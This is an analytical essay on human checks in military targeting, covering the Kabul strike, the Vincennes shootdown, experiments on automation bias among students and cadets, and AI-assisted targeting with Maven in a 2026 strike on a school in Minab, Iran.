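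Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported on the strike that November. He found no violation of the law, and attributed the mistake to errors in execution combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one.

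The Reaper crews who watched a man for weeks in Afghanistan said that long observation encouraged restraint. In Kabul, eight hours of watching probably made the mistake harder to correct, because each ordinary errand looked like more evidence against Ahmadi. Said recommended adding people to the strike team to challenge its assumptions. Their usefulness would depend on their authority. In the British case of the toddler in the backpack, an acting sergeant could call an abort and argue about it afterwards, while the screeners in Florida could only send messages.

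### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser's crew fired two missiles at the plane.

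*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to argue that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right, can be as harmful as trusting a machine too much. It says that AEGIS, the ship's combat system, "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that description. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that AEGIS "was never advertised" as being able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which was up to the crew.

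AEGIS recorded accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off. The only transponder code the system received from the aircraft fitted an airliner. A military aircraft could have sent the same kind of code, so the data were consistent with a civilian flight but did not prove it was one.

The crew supplied the wrong identity. Under standing orders, they labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" because it had come from Iran. A sailor then saw a different code on a separate display, one used by Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The code appeared only briefly and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to move that display's search area by hand and had first set it on the airport. Another crew member labelled the track as an F-14 on the large screen. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, observed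 that entering this in the system had produced a "positive, authoritative identification". Anyone looking at the screen after that saw a colleague's mistake as if it were information from the ship's sensors.

In the final minute or so, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the console in front of him, and later told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting it. The large screen could not display altitude, so the captain, Will Rogers, could not see the contradiction on it. Crist quoted an expert's suggestion that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that doesn't fit.

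One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was twenty nautical miles away, but he held off because his ship had detected no radar emissions from it. On another American ship, the USS Sides, two crew members concluded that it was a civilian flight and said they had reported this, but the officer they named did not remember hearing it. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away, believing he could wait no longer.

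Kahn and colleagues are therefore right that the crew had accurate data but relied on a wrong judgement instead under stress. However, the crew had no machine recommendation to reject, so the case resembles the Kabul strike more than it resembles algorithm aversion. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the crew took an airliner to be part of the attack it expected.

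Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe argued that Rogers would probably have fired even without the mistakes, because the aircraft would still have been approaching, not answering warnings, and assumed to be an enemy. If Crowe was right, the important failure was the order, issued before the flight took off, that made "enemy" the default label. Under that order, Rogers needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, and he had only a few minutes to find it. Crist undertook to correct the order.

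The ship's tapes are the best evidence here, and they contradict the memories of several crew members, who recalled the aircraft at 7,000 or 8,000 feet when it was above 12,000. Crowe's first public account was also wrong about the aircraft's speed, altitude and route, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. He and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, disciplined nobody. They announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

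### Why Ramos still wants a person to decide

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, he had radio intercepts indicating that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

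Ramos wrote this personal account seventeen years later, so it is subject to the usual errors of memory. It is more credible than most because he blames himself. It also describes a harder problem than Kunduz, since he had several sources that all agreed. But those sources may not have been independent, because snipers who know that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy when something moves.

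Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it decide. In his view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to misidentify. In close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers interpret intent from context and behaviour, while a computer compares the scene with statistical patterns without understanding it.

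His division of labour is sensible, but his own case does not support it well, because experienced soldiers used context to interpret what they saw and were wrong. The Vincennes case also suggests that his exception for airspace is too broad, since an uncluttered sky makes an aircraft easier to track but does not show who is on board. Flight 655 was inside a recognised air corridor when the missiles hit it.

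### Moving judgement earlier

CNA argues the opposite, using a larger set of cases. On 15 May 2011 American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar, eastern Afghanistan, saw four people who seemed to be digging on a ridge. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one appeared to have a weapon slung across their back. The commander approved an attack. The people on the ridge were girls using sickles to cut grass for their animals and headscarves to carry it. The attack killed one girl and wounded four other people, all of them between 6 and 17.

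In another of CNA's cases, in February 2010, a sniper killed a farmer who climbed out of a ditch carrying something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police with the snipers realised he was a local man only after he was dead.

Soldiers also misidentify each other. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 19 of 109 American casualties came from friendly fire. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on a column of vehicles and suspected it was a recognition panel. Their controller said no friendly forces were nearby, so they decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. Like Klein, they had asked the right question but received a wrong answer.

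A few days later a Patriot air defence system mistook an American fighter for a ballistic missile. The operator switched the firing units to operate mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically within seconds, killing the pilot. The operator had information available that the aircraft was friendly. This may have been automation bias, although one case is not enough to distinguish trust in the machine from haste.

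According to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. The rest include people near a valid target whom nobody had noticed. CNA concludes from this that requiring a human to pull the trigger will not eliminate the risk to civilians. That conclusion is sound but limited, because CNA selected cases in which the person at the trigger failed, and such a person may still prevent many bad strikes.

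It proposes moving human judgement to earlier stages, where people have more time. The proposal is modelled on changes McChrystal made after an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 that killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate. Planners began to consider the risks to civilians before an operation and to prepare alternatives, such as placing snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff studied the pattern of life, meaning what civilians in a place normally do. International forces then caused fewer casualties, with no apparent harm to the mission or to friendly troops.

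CNA would apply the same approach to autonomous weapons. It wants governments to compare how often autonomous and human-operated weapons hit the wrong people. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires.

The Afghan figures support the proposal but don't prove it, because a decline after a change in policy could have other causes, and the strikes in Kunduz, Uruzgan and Kunar all happened after McChrystal took command in June 2009. Early judgement can also do harm. The early warnings about a white Corolla and an attack on the 4 July weekend both made people more confident in a false identification. A pattern-of-life study is different because the people watching can learn from it what innocent behaviour looks like. Soldiers who knew that girls in Kunar cut grass on that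 ridge would have had another explanation for the sickles. Such knowledge can go out of date, which is one of the concerns about the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, so somebody still has to look again before the weapon hits.

### Counting missed and mistaken halts

An invented example shows what is needed to measure how well a reviewer makes that final check. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes. Of these, 20 are wrong, meaning that someone should stop them on the facts or the law, and the other 980 are sound. The reviewer stops half of the wrong strikes and 5 per cent of the sound ones, so she catches 10 wrong strikes, misses 10, and halts 49 sound ones.

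A weaker reviewer stops only a quarter of the wrong strikes and the same 5 per cent of the sound ones. He catches 5 wrong strikes, misses 15, and halts 49 sound ones by mistake. A reviewer who stopped 5 per cent of strikes at random would catch 1 wrong strike on average.

| Reviewer in the invented example | Wrong strikes caught | Wrong strikes missed | Sound strikes halted | All halts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
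| Stops half of the wrong strikes | 10 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Stops a quarter of the wrong strikes | 5 | 15 | 49 | 54 |
| Stops 5 per cent at random | 1 | 19 | 49 | 50 |

All three halt a similar number of strikes in total. The better reviewer catches twice as many wrong strikes as the weaker one but halts only five more strikes overall. A force that announced how many strikes it had called off would therefore reveal almost nothing about how well it protects civilians.

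Most of the better reviewer's halts are also mistaken. Only 10 of her 59 are correct, because sound strikes greatly outnumber wrong ones. She halts about five sound strikes for every wrong one she catches, while the weaker reviewer halts about ten. Preventing another Uruzgan is well worth five mistaken halts if each means trying again an hour later, but it may not be if each lets someone like bin Laden escape.

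Under CNA's proposal, the reviewer's record could mislead her superiors. If better planning cuts the wrong strikes from 20 to 10, the same reviewer catches 5 and misses 5, so half as many wrong strikes get through. She still halts about 50 sound strikes, so only about one in eleven of her halts is correct, compared with one in six before. A commander who looked only at her record might conclude that she had become a nuisance, although her judgement and caution had not changed.

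No military appears to publish the numbers needed for this calculation on real strikes. Outsiders would need a record of every planned strike and why it ended, as well as how many of the strikes were wrong and how many of the halts were mistaken. Forces sometimes publish how many weapons they released or how many civilians they believe they killed. Neither figure gives the number of missed halts, because a lawful strike can kill civilians, and a strike that should have been stopped may kill people nobody counts. CNA's finding about misidentification doesn't give that number either, because it is a share of casualties, not strikes.

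Mistaken halts are the hardest of these quantities to measure, and a force may not know how many it has made. Investigators went to Kunduz because people had been killed there, but nobody sends a team to a house that was not bombed. By the time anyone can check whether the man inside was the intended target, he has usually left.

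## Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

Mistaken halts are hard to count in war, but researchers running an experiment know the right answer and can count every error. They can also randomly assign people to receive good or bad advice.

Psychologists look in particular for automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice. Automation bias leads commanders to carry out a strike they should have called off if the machine wrongly reports an enemy, and to call off a strike by mistake if it wrongly reports civilians.

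### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a simulated drone mission around a memory test. In their first study, 135 students each visited twelve destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemy fighters and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to recall the missing mark and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

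A humanoid robot then gave its opinion. It had told the students that it could process such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It could not actually process the images, and it agreed with the student in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the student was right. The student then identified the target and rated their confidence again, heard the robot's reaction, and either fired a missile or withdrew, but never found out whether they had been right.

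The researchers wanted the students to take the deaths seriously, so they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also told the students that any enemies left alive would kill civilians, so refusing to fire at anyone would not protect the innocent.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and in 61.9 per cent their decision to fire or withdraw went against their first identification. When it agreed, they kept their identification 98.8 per cent of the time. Their first identifications were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Since it disagreed half the time, accuracy over the whole mission fell by about nine percentage points. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared as a projection.

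In the second study, 423 American adults did the task online. Some saw the humanoid, some a talking machine with cameras, and some the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. When the robot disagreed, people reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications and 66.7 per cent of their decisions to kill. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. People's first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. A machine does not need a face to have this effect, since the reversal rate was 65.1 per cent with the text box and 67.9 per cent with the humanoid.

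Students who gave in to the robot had an average initial confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who held out. Those who gave in were no surer of their new answers, with an average confidence of 48. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points in both studies, although its agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. Colonel Klein's seven calls to one informant at Kunduz may have reassured him in a similar way.

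In both studies, people who first took the target for civilians were less likely to reverse their decision than people who first took it for enemies. The estimated difference was larger for the decision to fire than for the identification. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to refrain. If so, a faulty machine would more easily lead people to stop a strike that should go ahead than to carry out one that should be stopped. The effect was small compared with the effect of the robot's disagreement.

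"Overtrust" is a slightly unfair word for what these people did. They had no way of knowing that the robot was guessing, and those in the second study rated it as better at the task than themselves. An uncertain person who defers to a partner apparently built for the job is acting reasonably on the information available, even if the outcome is bad. The studies had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to anyone who contradicted them.

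### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues, who cited the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, did include human advisers in their experiment. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from a 2022 survey that used the same task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

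Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and were told each time whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, with some of the features partly or wholly obscured.

After their first answer, most participants received advice from what the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and could not change their answer.

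For their main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check it against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent and the public in 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone than the public to automation bias but about equally prone to algorithm aversion. The evidence is much stronger for the conclusion about automation bias.

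### What the percentages count

The 3.9 per cent figure is 20 rounds out of 516. The AI gave wrong advice in only about half of those rounds, so the cadets had roughly 258 opportunities to follow it.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which people followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
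| Rounds with wrong advice, if half were wrong | 258 | 796 |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates come from a statistical model that used only the rounds with wrong advice. It controlled for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and beliefs about it. The adjusted estimates are about twice the unadjusted figures because the denominator is about half as large, and the adjustment itself changes little. The model covered 870 rounds, somewhat fewer than half of the 2,108 in the table, probably because some participants had not answered every background question. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice a little less than half as often as the public.

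The same check casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. Cadets "rejected" right advice 229 times, which would be 89 per cent of the about 258 rounds in which they received it. For the public it would be 90 per cent. These rates are hard to believe, and the count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from the AI and kept hers would then be counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

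A better measure would count only people whose first answer was wrong and whom the AI correctly contradicted. Practice scores give a rough estimate of their number. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and young members of the public in 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets rejected a correct contradiction about half the time and the public about four-fifths of the time. These estimates could be well off, because the later rounds had a time limit, but they show that the groups could differ greatly despite their matching figures of about 45 per cent.

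The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, about what they would get by guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer her own answer to the AI's, so cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were better at the task. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

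The three years between the samples also weaken the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed much by 2025. But chatbots became commonplace in those years, which could have changed how willing people were to take a machine's advice on the same task. The samples also differ in other ways. The cadets volunteered in return for a small course bonus, 72 per cent of them were men, and they attended a single American academy. A new civilian sample in 2025 would have made it easier to tell whether the cadets' military education had helped. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it did.

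The best evidence of the cadets' good judgement is how they responded to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The study's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the contrast is more informative than the exact levels. It suggests that cadets were weighing the advice and not just being stubborn. An officer can do the same in war only if someone has tested the software properly and told her the results.

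### A little knowledge of AI

In the full nine-country survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

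The survey counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a switching rate of 25 per cent should not be read as an error rate. The model that produced the curve also predicts individual choices only slightly better than one that ignores people's characteristics. Very few people were at the expert end, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Still, if the curve is real, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more likely to defer to it than no course would.

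People in the survey also judged humans and machines by different standards. They switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive testing and training. When the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint design, in which the researcher varies several features of a system at once and estimates how much each one affects people's answers. Non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight each increased officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. The officers tried to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

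Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary (Lushenko, 2024), likewise reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Both experiments measured what people said about trust. An officer can want human control and still accept a recommendation too quickly when she is tired and has forty more to review. The students who followed a robot that was guessing had also heard that it could be wrong.

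### When the advice is moral

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets a problem that, unlike identifying an aircraft, required moral judgement. The cadets worked in a simulated command centre for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Six million people would die if they saved all the civilians, and four million if they saved all the soldiers. The other three options were compromises.

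Each cadet made a first choice alone. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. These were 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, almost exactly the same share. Next, the adviser recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Every cadet who changed at this stage chose to protect more civilians. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

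Some of the written explanations sound like moral intuition. One cadet accepted a compromise to lower the death toll but would not choose the option that killed only civilians, because it "would make me a monster". Others wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but overall the robot influenced the cadets about as much as the human adviser did. With so few cadets, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

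The cadets' return to protecting civilians is encouraging, but the design makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. Every cadet heard the recommendation to protect civilians last, so its effect may have come partly from the order. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answer without advice. The cadets may have been correcting a mistake or just following the most recent recommendation. The difference matters to an army because nobody in a real targeting cell is likely to supply the opposite recommendation.

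In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found that advice from an AI influenced moral choices about as much as advice from a human. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to follow it. Advice to maximise overall benefit had little effect. Tossell's cadets were more receptive to such advice, perhaps because they could move one step along a scale instead of having to choose between extremes.

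The experiment closest to a commander's decision to halt a strike had cadets act as drone operators (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2025, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*). The cadets decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The researchers varied the "moral behavior" of an AI that worked with the cadets and found that it influenced their decisions.

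The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, meaning the feeling of having caused an outcome. An indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations. When asked directly, however, cadets reported feeling less responsible while working with an AI. A person who feels less responsible for a strike may feel less need to stop it. The experiment used cadets in a simulation, so it cannot show how strong the effect would be among officers who have lived with the consequences of earlier strikes.

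### Why the results differ

The robot study and the aircraft study probably differ most in whether people could check the advice. The students could not see the mark on the photograph again, so they had only a fading memory and the robot's advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could still compare the wings and tail with the guide. Targeting decisions involve both kinds of claim. An officer can check a report that a vehicle is a school bus by looking at it, but she cannot quickly check a claim, based on months of intercepted calls, that the man inside commands a rocket unit.

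Part of the apparent gap also arises because the studies counted different things. Holbrook and colleagues reported how often people gave in when the robot contradicted them, whether or not it was right. Kahn and colleagues included rounds in which a person was already wrong and the AI agreed. By an estimate that again uses the practice scores, cadets gave in to a wrong contradiction about 10 per cent of the time and the young public about 35 per cent. Both figures are lower than the 58 and 67 per cent in the robot studies, but for the public the gap is much smaller than the one between the published rates.

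Difficulty affects the results similarly. Harder rounds raised switching by three or four percentage points in the nine-country survey, and in the robot studies less confident people gave in more often. This is partly sensible, since people who don't know the answer should be more open to advice. It becomes dangerous when the task is hard for the person and the machine for the same reason, such as dust over a road that can hide a child from both.

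The effect of high stakes is much less clear. Pictures of civilians and of the damage from a drone strike did not stop most people from following the robot when it disagreed with them. But Holbrook and colleagues did not run a version with trivial stakes for comparison, so the images may still have made people more careful. People were more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians, which suggests that the moral content had some effect.

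Training may explain some of the difference between cadets and civilians, although people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Nearly half the cadets still changed their answer to the soldiers-and-civilians dilemma after one recommendation. The skills that help an officer spot a wrong wing shape may not help her resist a bad moral argument.

### Conditions closer to a real strike

All of these results come from settings that differ from a targeting cell, and the differences could make human checks look either stronger or weaker. In the robot and aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice. An analyst using a decision-support system may see the software's recommendation first and never form an independent view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, and cite a study of meal planning in which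 this reduced overtrust. But in their own experiments, participants had already committed to an answer, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than an army would tolerate. If a real system is wrong 20 times in 1,000, its users may see dozens of good recommendations before a bad one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A very reliable system could therefore make fewer bad recommendations but also make people less likely to catch them. Experiments of ten or twelve rounds cannot establish which effect would be larger over months of use.

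The aircraft experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. This is a serious gap for targeting, because software may identify the right building but fail to flag the family next door. The reviewer then has no wrong statement to reject and must notice what is missing without being prompted to look for it.

The robot and aircraft studies also leave out the central moral question, which is whether to call off an attack on a correctly identified target because of the civilians beside it. Participants in the robot study only had to work out whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. Tossell's cadets did weigh civilian lives, but they were dividing millions of deaths in the abstract and had no strike to stop. Salatino and colleagues included both enemies and collateral damage, but tested cadets. None of these experiments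 tested serving officers on this decision.

Researchers could test this without much difficulty by showing serving officers a confirmed target and an estimate of civilian deaths within legal limits, and randomly giving half of them a decision-support system's recommendation to attack. They would then compare how many in each group refused. Those who refused would then hear, like the colonel in the invented example of the radio house, that a general had approved the strike and that new intelligence had removed any doubt about the target. Officers who still refused would probably be acting on moral intuition, and comparing their numbers in the two groups would show whether the software had made such refusals less common.

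## What is known about AI-assisted targeting in use

Armed forces have used decision-support systems on real targets for nearly a decade. They publish very little about the results, so most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the software, groups that count deaths, and unnamed officials who talk to reporters. The American Maven Smart System is the best documented. US Central Command was using it when American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and many officials have since talked about what went wrong.

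### From sensor to approval in Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military targeting. Google worked on it at first but pulled out after thousands of its employees objected, and Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main products. Contractors trained computer-vision algorithms on drone video and other imagery to detect objects such as people and vehicles. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines the results with other intelligence on one screen. Every American combatant command now uses it, as the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

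The system takes in data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. It draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026. Algorithms mark possible targets, and the system plots them on a map with their coordinates and a description of each. It can then suggest which ones to attack, help staff rank them, and calculate the munitions and fuel each attack would need. Staff do much of this by clicking and dragging, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but a commander still decides whether to strike.

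Accounts differ on how much of this work a language model does. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven and is far from able to make targeting decisions. Military Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures may be out of date, and they matter most for dynamic targeting, where the software has to find something new. For deliberate targets, such as a naval base that has been on file for years, Maven mostly helps people assemble, rank and process information they already have, so an old mistake in the file can go uncorrected.

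### Over 1,000 targets in a day

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure is the pace of the strikes, not the time a person spent checking each target. Central Command had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, and its staff could review many of them at once before the war began.

In a hypothetical example, 40 reviewers divide 1,000 targets among themselves and work 12 hours each, which gives them almost 29 minutes per target. A single reviewer working 12 hours would have about 43 seconds per target. The first day of bombing could look the same in both cases, so nobody can calculate the review time per target without knowing how many people did the reviewing and for how long.

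Officials have given a rougher but more relevant measure. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and checking that each target suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's findings. Even this does not show how long anyone spent looking at the evidence for a particular building.

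Claims about staff numbers need similar care. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, said that a 20-person targeting team had outperformed the 2,000-person cell used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) places this team at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where the 18th Airborne Corps is based. Whitworth was describing the corps's earlier work, not the campaign in Iran.

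Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, did make a claim about Iran in a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about a thousand targets in 2003, while one person had now done equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, this would make one planner more than a thousand times as productive as a planner in 2003. Sankar was promoting his company's product. His figure for the 2003 staff is also at most a twentieth of Whitworth's, so the two men were probably counting different jobs.

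### The strike on the school

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. It stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval compound, which was still less than a hundred metres away. When the war began that morning, the school announced that it was closing, and teachers called parents to ask them to collect their children. Many bereaved parents said the strike came half an hour or less after this notice.

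Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the site. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said she was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11.16 when the first struck the school steps, and that the second followed less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too. Airwars (2026) collected these accounts from Iranian and foreign media.

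Published death tolls range from just over 150 to more than 180. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults. But Iranian officials had also given 168 as the total number killed, so some reports may have mistaken an early total for the number of children.

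In April the Minab prosecutor reduced the official death toll from 168 to 156. His list consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars looked for independent evidence of each death and had earlier confirmed 152. By 8 October it had counted at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The Airwars count is the best available because others can check each name, although many of its sources are Iranian news outlets working under censorship.

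### Where someone could have noticed

The mistake was years old. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and a satellite picture from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility.

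The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, which already shows the playground. The officials may have used an older picture than the report suggests, or not recognised the school in the one they used. The school also had its own website, which anyone could have found.

Lawyers examine the targets on Central Command's list, but their review depends on the accuracy of the file. A lawyer reading that a compound was a Guard naval base would have had no reason to object.

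Commanders did receive a warning that much of the intelligence was old. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases and approved the strikes for the sake of "expediency". The alerts told users to verify the information again, and analysts could not update all of it before the attack, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is the clearest missed chance to call off a strike, since commanders could have withheld the targets with expired intelligence and struck the rest. However, the warnings seem to have covered many sites, so a commander who read them would have learned that the file was old but not that children were in the building.

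Reviewers normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite pictures, pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab. A reviewer who saw only one picture might not have known that a wall was new.

No specialist in protecting civilians reviewed the site. The rules did not require it, and Central Command had cut its team for this work from ten people to one. Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would have taken that person almost seven days without sleep.

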